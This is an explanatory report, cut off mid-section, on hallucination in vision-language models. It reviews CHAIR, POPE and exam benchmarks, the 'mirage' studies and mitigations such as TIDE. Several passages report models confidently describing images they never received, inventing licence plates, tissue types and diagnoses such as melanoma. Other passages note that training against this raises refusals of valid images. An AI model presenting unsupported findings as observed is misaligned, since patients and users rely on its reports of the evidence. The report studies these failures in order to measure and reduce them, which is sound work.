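# Hallucination in vision-language models: what standard evaluations miss in medicine, finance and inspection

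## What hallucination means in models that read images, and how it is usually scored

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text and produces text. A user can give it a holiday photograph and ask what is in it, or a scanned page and ask for the total at the bottom. The best-known general-purpose models, Claude, GPT and Gemini, accept images. Hospitals, banks and factories have started trying vision-language models on X-rays, invoices and photographs of parts.

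Hallucination in these models is output presented as fact that the image or other supplied evidence does not support. Researchers in machine translation and image captioning began using the word around 2018 and 2019. Most of the scores that have since become standard are based on captions of everyday photographs or exam-style questions about pictures, and each score misses some errors.

### From pixels to words

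Most vision-language models whose design is public have three parts, which *HTDC* (2026), a paper on reducing hallucination, lists as a vision encoder, a projector and a large language model. The encoder is a neural network that cuts the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers summarising its content. The projector, a much smaller network, converts those numbers into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then takes in the converted patches and the user's question and writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, given everything that came before.

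Alibaba's open Qwen models are an example. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the projector compresses each two-by-two block of visual features into a single token, so a faint line or a decimal point has to survive that step to be of much use later. To keep more of the detail, the designers also feed features from three depths of the encoder into the first layers of the language model. After that, the image gets no special treatment. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the patches in the previous generation, Qwen 2.5 VL, as entering the language model's context "like the embedding of any other token". Newer models mix the media earlier. Developers trained Qwen3.5, for example, on interleaved text, images and video instead of adding vision to a finished text model. Even so, *Ovis-Embedding* (2026), which builds on Qwen3.5, describes a separate encoder that still turns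 each picture into tokens and inserts them among the words.

The language part therefore uses both the tokens from the picture and learned patterns of which words follow which. The visual tokens usually determine the answer when the picture is sharp and the object large, but when the visual signal is weak, the word patterns can supply the answer, and the result reads just as fluently. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from an older kind of captioning system, which described a plate of food "with broccoli and a fork" when there was no fork. A model given only the image predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while a model given only the preceding words ranked "fork" first. Among the systems tested, those that hallucinated more also made more of these language-driven mistakes.

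In *NoLan*, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model from 2023. Shown a picture of Snow White with six dwarfs, the model answered "seven", and it gave the same answer with no picture. The researchers then measured how much the image changed the model's predictions on simple questions about whether an object was present. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. The divergence between the predictions with the image and those of the language part alone averaged 1.20 when the model answered correctly and 0.46 when it answered wrongly. This is only a correlation, and pictures that are hard to read would produce it too.

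Their second step is better evidence, because it intervenes. Write *l*ₘ for the score that the model gives a candidate token when it has the image, and *l*ᵤ for the score from the text alone. Ren and colleagues replaced *l*ₘ with

*l*ₘ + α(*l*ₘ − *l*ᵤ),

which penalises tokens that the words by themselves already favoured; α sets the strength. Accuracy on a standard test of object questions rose by up to 6.45 percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 and up to 7.21 for Qwen-VL. So language habits were causing at least some of the errors. Both are small models, several generations behind those of December 2026, and their error rates say little about current ones. The route by which the error arises remains open to any model that writes its answer token by token from mixed evidence. At the extreme, a model describes an image that nobody gave it, an error known as a mirage.

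### Kinds of error

Early work sorted hallucinations into invented objects, wrong attributes and wrong relations. A model invents an object if it describes "a woman sitting on a bench" when the photograph shows her standing on a pavement with no bench. It gets an attribute wrong if it calls a red bicycle blue, and a relation wrong if it places a dog on a table when the dog is underneath. Later schemes added miscounting and misread text, such as reading a shop's closing time as 8 when the sign shows 6.

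Many hallucination measures do not count omissions, so a model is not penalised if everything it says about a street scene is true but it leaves out the cyclist coming towards the camera. For their dataset, Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, ask whether what the model wrote is true of the image, not whether it described everything. They also instruct annotators to leave hedged statements ("it looks like") unmarked, because they want models to express uncertainty. Ignoring omissions is sensible for holiday photographs, because a caption is a summary, but a radiology report that leaves out a tumour is a serious failure even if every statement in it is true.

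People disagree about where the error lies even in plain statements. Mickus and colleagues collected 18,400 answers from five recent open models and 1,600 answers in which human writers had planted mistakes, in four languages, with three annotators for nearly every item. Agreement was highest on the planted mistakes and lowest on randomly chosen model output. When one model wrote that a black sheep was grazing, its head bent to the grass, one annotator marked the entire answer as invention and the other two marked different parts of it. Any hallucination rate based on human labels therefore reflects some of this disagreement.

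### What is true, what the model could see, and which source wins

Researchers sometimes disagree about whether an answer is a hallucination because they define the term differently. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, give the example of a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where he lives, a model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. They show that a researcher who studies summaries would call the reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies general knowledge would call it correct.

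Their remedy is to make every test specify three things. The *reference world* is whatever counts as true for the task: a document, a database, the state of a chessboard. The *view* is the part of that world available to the model. The *conflict policy* determines which source takes precedence when two conflict. Using these, an evaluator splits an answer into separate claims and labels each one true, false or unknown. The answer counts as a hallucination if at least one claim is false. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark on this definition, using worlds that a computer specifies completely so that it can also score the answers.

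Judging an answer about a picture requires all three. Suppose a photograph shows a shelf label that reads £3.50, but the accompanying message says the price is £2.50. If the task is to read the label, the image takes precedence and "£2.50" is a hallucination. If the message came from the shop's price database and the label is out of date, "£2.50" is correct. If glare hides the digits, the price is still part of the reference world but is outside the view, and the only well-supported answer is that the label is unreadable.

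The definition leaves one gap for image work, because it does not count a claim as a hallucination if its truth is unknown. Mickus and colleagues do count factual claims that nobody can verify from the image. If a model writes that the woman on the phone is talking to her sister, the sentence is a hallucination only under their definition. This stricter reading suits medicine and finance better, because readers there rely on the text as a report of the evidence. Liu and colleagues concede other limits: someone must still decide how to split an answer into claims, sources may conflict with no obvious way to choose between them, and open-ended tasks have no complete reference world. They also answer researchers who see hallucination mainly as a failure of calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often answers are right. They reply that a model can decline to answer when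 its confidence is low, but the task still fails if its picture of the world is wrong.

### CHAIR: counting invented objects in captions

Rohrbach and colleagues introduced the first widely used measure in 2018. CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance, compares the objects that a caption names with those actually in the picture:

CHAIRᵢ = number of hallucinated objects ÷ number of objects mentioned

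CHAIRₛ = number of captions with a hallucinated object ÷ number of captions

CHAIRᵢ is the fraction of objects named in a caption that are absent from the image, so lower is better. If a caption names five objects and one is absent, CHAIRᵢ is 0.2. Rohrbach and colleagues used photographs from MSCOCO, a public collection with 80 types of labelled object, and a list of synonyms that maps words such as "player" to "person". They combined the labels with captions people wrote for the same photographs, because either source alone missed objects and made the error rate look too high.

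CHAIR was needed because existing scores could rank a caption with an invented object above one without. One system described a photograph as a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench. There was no bench, and another system's caption did not mention one. CIDEr, which measures similarity to human captions, gave the first caption 0.87 and the second 0.54. CHAIRᵢ, the share of mentioned objects that are not in the image, was 0.33 for the first and zero for the second. Optimising for CIDEr could also increase hallucination. In one captioning system, it raised the CIDEr score from 107.6 to 117.2 and the share of captions with an invented object from 8.4% to 13.6%.

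CHAIR recognises only a fixed list of objects, so it does not penalise a wrong colour or digit. It also favours short captions, since a model that correctly names one object per picture gets a perfect score. Some researchers therefore also report recall, the share of the objects present that the caption mentions, as *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) does. CHAIR scores also change with the wording of the request. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked the original LLaVA for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description" of the same images. The share of captions with an invented object rose from 32.7% to 62.7%.

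### POPE, and the model that always says yes

Li and colleagues proposed a simpler test, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which asks yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" They asked six questions about each of 500 photographs, three about objects that were present and three about objects that were absent. The absent objects came in three grades of difficulty: random objects, objects common in the whole collection, and "adversarial" objects that often appear with those in the picture, such as a keyboard beside a laptop. InstructBLIP, the best of the five models tested, scored 88.7% on the random questions and 74.4% on the adversarial ones.

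Another of the five, MultiModal-GPT, answered yes to every question in the common-object and adversarial sets. Its accuracy was 50%, no better than random guessing, but it scored 66.67 on F1, which Li and colleagues used as their main measure. F1 combines precision (the share of yes answers that are right) with recall (here, the share of present objects to which the model says yes). A model that always says yes has perfect recall, and F1 does not count correct no answers.

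Balanced accuracy deals with this. It is the average of two shares, the positive cases answered correctly and the negative cases answered correctly. A model that always says yes gets 100% of the first and none of the second, hence 50%, whatever the mix of questions. The other two scores depend heavily on the mix:

| Questions whose right answer is yes | Accuracy of a constant yes | F1 of a constant yes | Balanced accuracy of a constant yes |
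|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 18.2 | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 66.7 | 50% |
| 95% | 95% | 97.4 | 50% |

POPE asks about equal numbers of present and absent objects, so plain accuracy and balanced accuracy are equal. Other tests use uneven numbers. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) uses POPE and adds a second set with one present and three absent objects per image, on which a model that always answered no would be right 75% of the time.

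LLaVA's F1 on POPE stayed between 66.67 and 68.65 across four wordings of the question, which Li and colleagues took as evidence that POPE is more stable than CHAIR. But LLaVA answered yes at least 95% of the time, and a model that always answers yes would get almost the same F1. The stability may therefore come mostly from LLaVA's habit of answering yes.

In a second case, Ren and colleagues tested whether the encoder or the language part was at fault. They took the questions that LLaVA-1.5 had got wrong and checked whether its image encoder alone could tell if the object was there. They report that it could, with 83% accuracy. But their precision (83.7%) and recall (98.3%) imply that the object was present in about 82% of these cases, so always answering yes would have been nearly as accurate. Where the object was absent, the encoder was right only about 15% of the time, which puts its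 balanced accuracy at roughly 57%. The experiment shows that the encoder often detected objects whose presence the full model denied. It provides very little evidence about invented objects, so the argument that the language part is at fault has to rest on the intervention described earlier.

### Exam questions, and what current model reports contain

The third common measure is accuracy on questions with a fixed set of answers. MMMU consists of college-level questions with images, and MMMU-Pro is a harder version with more options per question. VQA-RAD contains questions that clinicians wrote about radiology images, and many are yes-or-no questions. The score is the share of answers that match the key. Random guessing scores about 25% with four options and 10% with ten. Only the final answer counts, so a model can get credit for the right letter after describing something that is not in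 the image. Answering "I can't tell" usually scores the same as a confident mistake.

CHAIR, POPE and the original exam sets date from 2018 to 2024. Academic work on reducing hallucination still uses CHAIR and POPE; *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), for example, reports CHAIR. Public rankings also still use exam accuracy. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports a score of 89.31% on MMMU for that model, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* cites component tests from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, including MMMU-Pro.

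Developers' reports have moved towards work tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists four multimodal tests, including Chartography, which tests chart reading, and OSWorld 2.0, which tests operating a computer through its screen. The four do not include CHAIR or POPE. The card covers hallucination mainly under honesty, using factual questions that the model answers from memory and an audit that checks, among other things, whether the model hallucinates inputs.

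On Chartography, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 73.4% for its newest model, against 72.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 71.0% for GPT-6 Astra and 44.8% for Fable 5.1, which was then about two months old. Progress is fast, but the newest model still got more than a quarter of its answers wrong. The score also does not distinguish a slightly misjudged bar height from a number that appears nowhere on the chart.

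### What one average leaves out

An organisation that wants to use such a model needs to know which kinds of error it makes, but an average error rate combines them. HalluWorld shows how much the rates can differ, although it presents its worlds to the model as text, not images. In its grid-shaped worlds, GPT-5.5 hallucinated on 5.0% of questions overall, but on 0.4% of questions about what was directly in view and 25.3% of questions about what would happen next. In a set of software tasks, the same model's rate was 5.9% overall, but 23.1% where the correct answer was that the evidence was insufficient to tell. For a team whose documents are often incomplete, the 23.1% rate would be much more relevant than the overall rate.

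Errors also differ in how much harm they do. Two systems may each read 95% of receipts correctly, with one misreading shop names and the other misreading decimal points. Anthropic's card shows a similar trade-off in text. On factual questions, Mythos 5.1 declines to answer less often than its predecessor and gives both more right answers and more wrong ones, for nearly the same net score. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, which only the user of the system can judge.

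Standard scores also count errors that are easy to notice the same as errors that are hard to notice. Anyone who glances at the photograph can see that a caption has invented a bench, but a total given as 1,840 instead of 1,480 looks normal and will be missed unless someone checks the original image.

Finally, how often a model hallucinates depends on its inputs. Benchmarks often have an even split of positive and negative cases, while a factory or clinic has a different mix. Suppose an inspection model is right on 90% of defective parts and 90% of sound ones, which gives it a balanced accuracy of 90%. In a batch of 1,000 parts with 10 defective ones, it would catch nine and raise 99 false alarms, so about one alarm in twelve would be real. If 500 of the parts were defective, nine alarms in ten would be real.

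## Models that describe images they never received

The simplest way to produce a mirage is to ask about a picture without attaching one. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) at Stanford tested the leading models of late 2025 this way. Asked for the number on a licence plate, Gemini 3 Pro described a Texas plate reading BYR 3342. Asked how many people were in a crowd, it answered exactly ninety-eight. Asked which tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and each named the structures that supposedly identified the tissue.

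In a mirage, a model responds as if it had seen an image it never received, whereas most hallucinations add something false to a real input. The answer can still be right, because the wording of a question often points to it. A test that checks only final answers cannot detect mirages and may reward them.

### Two hundred questions with nothing attached

Asadi and colleagues wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions, with ten in each of 20 categories, from chest X-rays and retinal photographs to birds, circuit diagrams and handwriting. They sent each question on its own, with no image or other instructions. If a question would also make sense without a picture, such as one about the phase of the moon, they added "Answer based on the image." They used GPT-5 to check whether each reply mentioned a missing image or showed any uncertainty, and counted a reply that did neither as a mirage.

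Averaged over the categories, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time. When the team added an instruction like those evaluators often use, telling the model to base its statements on the visual evidence, most models' rates rose to between 90% and 100%.

The judge was given only the reply, so its reliability matters. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, gave the same judging instructions to a smaller model and compared its verdicts with human labels on 420 replies. The verdicts matched the labels closely for blank images (Cohen's kappa was at least 0.84, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). For wrong images, the smaller model counted too many mirages, often because it missed a plain statement that the picture did not match the question. The image is always missing in Phantom-0, so its rates are probably close to those human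 judges would have found.

The rates also depend on whether people use the model through an API or a chat app. Asadi and colleagues tested the models through APIs, which companies use to build their own products. In the developers' chat apps, the models detected the missing image more often, but when the researchers added "Number of attachments: 1" to the message, the models did about as badly as through the APIs.

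### Diagnoses without a scan

The team told Gemini 3 Pro that an image was attached when none was, and asked for a description and a final diagnosis. They did this 200 times each for a chest X-ray, a brain MRI, an ECG (a trace of the heart's electrical activity), a pathology slide and a photograph of a mole, with different random seeds. Replies that diagnosed a disease outnumbered those that said "normal" or gave no diagnosis, although these two were among the most common single outcomes. The most common diagnoses included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs emergency treatment.

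This result comes from one model, and the prompt contributes to it. It refers to "my" scan and asks for a diagnosis. People who write such messages usually have a reason to worry, and some of the skew may reflect that. Mirages can also err in the other direction. In Phantom-0, GPT-5 returned a neatly formatted report on a non-existent chest X-ray and found no acute abnormality, which could be worse for a patient than a false alarm.

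In practice, images can go missing by accident. An upload fails, or a program forwards the text of a message and drops the attachment. In a chain of AI agents, one agent may pass on a case without its pictures. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) gives sensor failures, privacy rules and the cost of acquiring an image as other reasons an image may be missing. A program that writes "one attachment" into every message before confirming that the file went through would recreate the wording that most suppressed the models' warnings.

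A misrouted file is harder to notice than a missing one, because if the system attaches another patient's X-ray or last week's screenshot, the input and the answer both look normal. Ahmed and colleagues point out that the person or program checking the output often never saw what the model was given. None of these researchers measured how often files are missing or misrouted in working systems, so the size of the risk is unknown. The no-image test is useful even where the risk is small, because it also shows how much of a benchmark score depends on the images.

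### How much of the score survives

Asadi and colleagues ran four models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) on six benchmarks with and without the images. Besides MMMU-Pro and VQA-RAD, these were MicroVQA, on microscope images; MedXpertQA-MM, on expert medical cases; and two tests on video. Their "mirage score" is

accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images.

On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy. Individual benchmarks ranged from about 60% to 99%, with the medical ones towards the top.

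The mirage score is inflated because it counts lucky guesses. On MedXpertQA-MM, which has five options per question, GPT-5.1 got 877 of 2,000 questions right without images (43.9%) and 65.5% right with them, for a mirage score of 67%. Random guessing would score 20%. GPT-5.1 beat that by 23.9 points without images and 45.5 points with them, so it kept about half of its advantage over guessing. The distortion is larger on yes-or-no tests, where a model that scored 70% with images and 50% by guessing without them would have a mirage score of 71%.

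The team also states that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. Their own counts for Gemini 3 Pro contradict this on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. On MicroVQA, the model correctly answered 335 of 1,042 questions without images, or 32.1%, and 68.8% with them, a gain of 36.7 points. Perhaps those counts come from a separate run.

Some success without images is also legitimate, since a case history can be enough for a diagnosis without the scan. Asadi and colleagues do not claim that models never use images. But if models score highly on a benchmark from text alone, the benchmark is a poor measure of how well they interpret images.

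Ahmed and colleagues ran a similar text-only control on five other models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that the effect of removing images varied widely between benchmarks. Average accuracy on MicroVQA was 57% without images and 60% with them. On DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents, it was 12% without images and 89% with them. These averages include only questions to which a model replied both with and without the image, and GPT-5.5 often returned nothing, but missing replies are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one on DocVQA.

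### A text-only model that beat radiologists

The most extreme result comes from ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 four-option questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters that cannot read images, on 100,000 of the public questions and answers without the X-rays. On the held-out test, it beat all the frontier models and exceeded the radiologists' average by more than 10%. It also wrote explanations full of visual findings, and the researchers could not tell some of these explanations from the reference ones. Alibaba had released the base model about nine months before the benchmark appeared, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the result.

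The comparison is uneven because the small model was trained on 100,000 questions in the style of the test, and nothing suggests that the frontier models or the radiologists had the same preparation. The human baseline is also small. In *ReXVQA* (2025), three readers answered questions on 200 cases and scored 65.66%, 69.70% and 77.27%. MedGemma, Google's medical vision-language model, scored 83.84% on the same cases.

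So we can learn little from the text-only model about radiologists, or about how MedGemma arrived at its answers. But a model can beat a human average on ReXVQA from the wording alone, so beating the same average with X-rays is weak evidence of skill at reading them. Models can pick up some of the cues without special training. The five that Ahmed and colleagues tested averaged 61% on ReXVQA without images, when guessing would give about 25%.

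### Asking for a guess is a weaker test

Benchmark designers have long known that some questions can be answered without the image. To find these questions, they often tell a model that the image is missing, ask for its best guess and discard the questions it gets right. Asadi and colleagues compared this method with leaving the image out without telling the model. GPT-5.1 had only the text in both conditions.

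Telling the model to guess lowered its accuracy on all three benchmarks the researchers tried. Of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects, the model scored higher without the instruction in 23, higher with it in five, and the same in two. The researchers suggest that a model told to guess reasons cautiously from what the question states, while a model that assumes it has the image also uses learned patterns about such questions and the images that usually accompany them. They inferred this from the scores and did not examine the model's internals. The drop could have a more ordinary cause, such as shorter reasoning when the model is told to guess.

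Whatever the cause, if a model gets fewer questions right when asked to guess, a benchmark filter based on guessing will keep questions that the model can answer without the image. A fair text-only control should use the same prompt as the real test and remove only the image.

The prompt also needs care because naming the benchmark in it raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images on both MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. This suggests the model had learned something about those tests during training.

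### B-Clean, and what its filter removes

Asadi and colleagues propose a way to repair an existing benchmark, which they call B-Clean:

1. Run every model in the comparison on the whole benchmark without images, and list the questions each one gets right.
2. Delete every question that appears on at least one list.
3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the benchmark's training questions and the deleted ones, and delete whatever else it can answer.
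4. Run all the models, with images, on what remains.

They applied it to three benchmarks and three models, skipping the optional step.

| | Questions before and after | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 1,042 → 240 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 68.8% → 23.2% | 63.5% → 22.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 → 514 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% | 65.9% → 39.1% |
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 → 428 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 81.0% → 72.8% | 68.0% → 68.2% |

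The right-hand number in each cell is not the model's true visual ability, because the filter removes questions that a model happened to guess as well as those that leak their answers. If three models picked at random among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions, and the filter would remove all of those. Adding models increases the share removed by chance. When Ahmed and colleagues applied the same rule with five models, it flagged 74% of MicroVQA, compared with the 71% that pure guessing would have flagged.

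In the published counts, GPT-5.1 got about 641 MicroVQA questions right with images and 456 without them, so it got at least 185 right only with the image. The cleaned set contains just 37 of its correct answers, so the filter must have deleted at least 148 questions that GPT-5.1 got right only with the image. The filter deleted them because one of the Gemini models had got them right without it.

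This still doesn't explain why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4%, below the roughly 20% expected from random guessing. A model that ignored images and always gave the same answer to the same question would score zero after filtering, because the filter deletes every question it gets right. GPT-5.1's result suggests that on many of the remaining questions, it gave the same wrong answer with the image as it had without it. Questions with a mistake in the answer key would also tend to survive the filter and lower every model's score.

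Asadi and colleagues say that B-Clean scores are only relative and should not be compared with those of models that were not included in the cleaning. The models' ranking changed less than the drops in their scores suggest. Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three benchmarks, and the other two models swapped places on two of them.

### Removing part of the picture

POPE, the test of yes-or-no questions about objects, shows a different weakness. Its questions are balanced, so the words alone are not much help. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that seven open models fell to near chance without the image. But randomly deleting 75% of the image tokens lowered accuracy by only about 3% for Qwen3-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B.

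Redundancy explains part of this. The encoder had already mixed information between patches before the researchers deleted any tokens, so the surviving tokens could still carry traces of the deleted ones. The researchers therefore edited the images as well. When they blacked out the object's exact pixels, Qwen3-VL-32B still answered that the object was present 90% of the time, down from 96%. A black silhouette of a baseball glove may be enough to identify it, and covering the whole rectangle around the object reduced the figure to 74%. But when they replaced the object with something unrelated, the six models tested still answered yes in 27% to 63% of cases.

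These models do use the image, but they often rely on the general scene, and POPE gives full credit for that. That reliance is a concern for any task in which the answer depends on one small region, such as a hairline fracture or a decimal point.

### Models released since mid-2026

Newer models still describe images they never received, but how often they do so now varies widely between models. In *Science Edge Evaluation*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 questions about laboratory images in chemistry, biology and materials science, after trying to remove questions that could be answered from the text alone. They then repeated the whole set without images and counted how often each model declined to answer and cited the missing image as the reason.

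| | Accuracy with images | Accuracy without images | Withheld an answer because the image was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.9% | 31.4% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.7% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 53.2% | 19.2% | 48.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 44.2% | 24.5% | 8.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 37.0% | 12.8% | 51.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30.6% | 20.9% | 3.0% |

Across all 28 models, the figure was 9.2%. OpenAI's models improved sharply within a few months, from 13.1% for GPT-5.5 and 15.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 48% for GPT-6 Astra. Google's and Anthropic's models changed little. The test did not include the newest releases, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

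These rates are not mirage rates. The prompt told the models to read the images and give the correct answer in a fixed format, which discourages them from declining, and a guess with a warning counted as an ordinary answer. Claude Opus 5.5's figure is the hardest to interpret because the model refused 500 of the questions even with images, and Han and colleagues counted refusals as wrong.

The table also shows how an accuracy score can hide better behaviour. Without images, Gemini 4 Argon scored 31.4% and GPT-6 Astra 19.9%, but GPT-6 Astra declined almost half the questions and answered about 38% of the rest correctly. Only a scoring rule that treats declining differently from a wrong answer would show this difference in behaviour.

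Javadov and colleagues tested a possible remedy, asking the model whether it has the information it needs, on ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They withheld one of two inputs, such as a film's poster or its plot summary, and asked the model to name the film's genres. The model also had to say whether its evidence was sufficient and what it would answer if it had the other input. When they then supplied that input, the genres changed for 70.1% of films in the typical case, but across all four tasks the typical model predicted a change at most 9.6% of the time.

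Not every changed answer was importantly different, since adding a single genre to a list counted as a change. The prompt also included a hint that repeating the same answer was fine if the missing input would add nothing. When the researchers removed that hint for two models, predicted changes on the film task rose from 10.3% to 32.0%, still well below the actual rate. The models' claims that they had enough information were therefore a poor safeguard. Models have similar trouble when only part of an image is missing. In *MissingBench-Verified* (2026), nine recent models recognised that an essential part was no longer visible in only 40% to 70% of edited images.

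### Why training allows it

Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to the way developers train these models. During training, a model sees a question *Q* and an image *V* and assigns probabilities to possible answers. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer *A*, averaged over many examples. A model that makes perfect use of both inputs can bring the loss down to H(*A* | *Q*, *V*), the uncertainty that remains once the question and the image are known. A model that ignores images can get no lower than H(*A* | *Q*). The penalty for never looking is the difference:

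H(*A* | *Q*) − H(*A* | *Q*, *V*) = I(*A*; *V* | *Q*).

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which is how much the image reduces your uncertainty about the answer if you already know the question.

If the wording of yes-or-no questions makes "yes" correct 90% of the time, the uncertainty without the image is 0.47 bits per question, and even a perfect reading of the image can't reduce the loss by more than that. If yes and no were equally likely, it could reduce the loss by a full bit. A model therefore gains less from using the images in a training set when the wording of the questions makes the answers easier to predict.

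This cannot be the whole explanation, because a model that ignored images would do much worse on scanned documents, where accuracy rose from 12% to 89% with the image. The second part of the argument applies even to such tasks. If every training example comes with the right image, the loss never depends on what the model does when the image is missing or wrong, so training doesn't discourage any particular response in those cases. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model then behaves as if it had the most likely image for that question. People tend to collect and publish medical images that show something noteworthy, so the most likely image often contains a disease. That would fit Gemini 3 Pro's alarming diagnoses.

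The first part is a theorem about the best possible model, and the second is a plausible assumption. Outsiders can't check what data OpenAI or Google trains on. GPT-6 Astra's 48% would make sense if OpenAI had begun to include training examples with missing images, but the result may have another cause.

### Teaching a model to decline, and the cost

Models may describe missing images because they never encounter that case in training. TIDE, a method proposed by Ahmed and colleagues, adds it. The first stage trains the projector to match each question with its own image among five candidates. In the second stage, the model sees each question four times, with the right image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind (such as another chest X-ray) and a wrong image of a different kind. It learns to answer only when the image is right and to decline in the other three cases, so 3,000 questions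 produce 12,000 training examples.

They tried the training on ten open models, some with several random seeds, for 15 runs in all. Before training, the models produced mirages on 45% to 88% of the invalid inputs, and afterwards on 3% to 18%. The drop was consistent, but the exact levels are uncertain because their judge also counted more mirages than human annotators did.

The second stage seems to account for most of the drop in the mirage rate. On the development set, one Qwen2.5-VL-7B run had a mirage rate of 6.1% with the second stage alone and 6.0% with both stages. The rate also depends on the kind of training example. When the researchers taught the same model to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images, its mirage rate was 77%. When they added only blank images, it learned to decline questions about those but still answered 92% of questions paired with the wrong image.

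The training also makes the models fail to answer questions about more valid images. Over four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average share of valid images that the model failed to answer rose from 2.6% to 14.8%, with individual runs between 3.5% and 25%. In one run of InternVL3-8B, the share reached 44%, and accuracy fell from 53% to 36%.

Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often bad inputs occur. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 requests arrive with a missing or wrong image, in the same proportions as in the test. With the Qwen averages, TIDE would cut mirages from 45 to about 9 but raise refusals of valid images from about 260 to about 1,470. A hospital might accept 1,200 extra refusals to prevent 36 invented findings, especially if a refusal only means that a person looks at the scan, but a company processing receipts might not. The balance can be adjusted after training. In one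 run, the researchers cut refusals of valid images from 29% to 10%, but mirages rose from 6% to 10%.

### Checking the image before the answer goes out

An organisation that buys access to a closed model cannot retrain it in this way, but it can check the inputs. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) built a detector around CLIP, a separate network that measures how well pictures and text match. The detector compares the question with each patch of the image at successive CLIP layers. If the picture is relevant, some patches should become more similar to the question in the later layers. The detector combines these trends with the overall match between picture and question, and needs no additional training.

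The researchers tested 14 models on about 19,000 inputs, of which a quarter were valid and the rest blank or wrong. They report mirages as a share of all inputs, so the highest possible rate is 75%. Converting to a share of the invalid inputs gives rates of 76% for Claude Opus 4.8, 92% for Kimi K3 and 97% for GPT-5.4. These rates are probably too high, because the judge checked only for expressions of uncertainty and could count an accurate description of the wrong picture as a mirage. The detector let through 10% of the invalid inputs. A larger version, which also prompts the model to check whether the image fits, let through 8% to 10% and took about 6% longer than the model alone.

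This approach, too, rejects many valid images. The basic detector sorted 83.5% of inputs correctly. Wrongly accepted images account for 7.5 of the remaining 16.5 percentage points. Blank images caused almost no errors, so most of the other 9 points must come from valid images that the detector rejected, which would be about a third of all valid images. The same subtraction gives about a fifth for the best version of the larger system.

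In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of two open models to detect mirage-like answers when an image was present. They counted an answer as mirage-like if the model gave nearly the same one without the image. This label is indirect, because the two answers can also match when the model has read the image correctly. On radiology questions, the best classifiers were right 96% to 98% of the time, but these worked on matched pairs of answers, which a live system would not have. Classifiers that saw one answer at a time mostly scored between 57% and 81%.

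Ben-Levi and colleagues suspect that models produce some mirages from the question's wording alone and others by forming something like a false internal picture. If so, removing hints from the questions would help only with the first kind. The team leaves the causal test of this idea to later work.

The hardest case for all these methods is still a wrong image of the right type, such as a different chest X-ray from the one the question is about. After TIDE, Qwen2.5-VL-7B still produced mirages on 24% of such images, compared with 0.4% of blank ones. On ReXVQA, the CLIP-based score was no better than chance at telling the right chest X-ray from another, since almost any chest X-ray looks relevant to a question about one. Comparing the patient identifier in the request with the one in the image file would catch many of these mix-ups without AI.

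## Changing the scan, the wording or the options to see whether the answer holds

Models rarely detect that they have been given the wrong chest X-ray, so evaluators can swap the scan to test whether an answer depends on it. Suppose a model correctly answers yes when asked whether an X-ray shows pneumonia. The evaluator then asks the same question about an X-ray from a patient without pneumonia. If the model reads X-rays, its answer should change. If it still answers yes, the wording of the question or a tendency to answer yes may have produced the first answer too.

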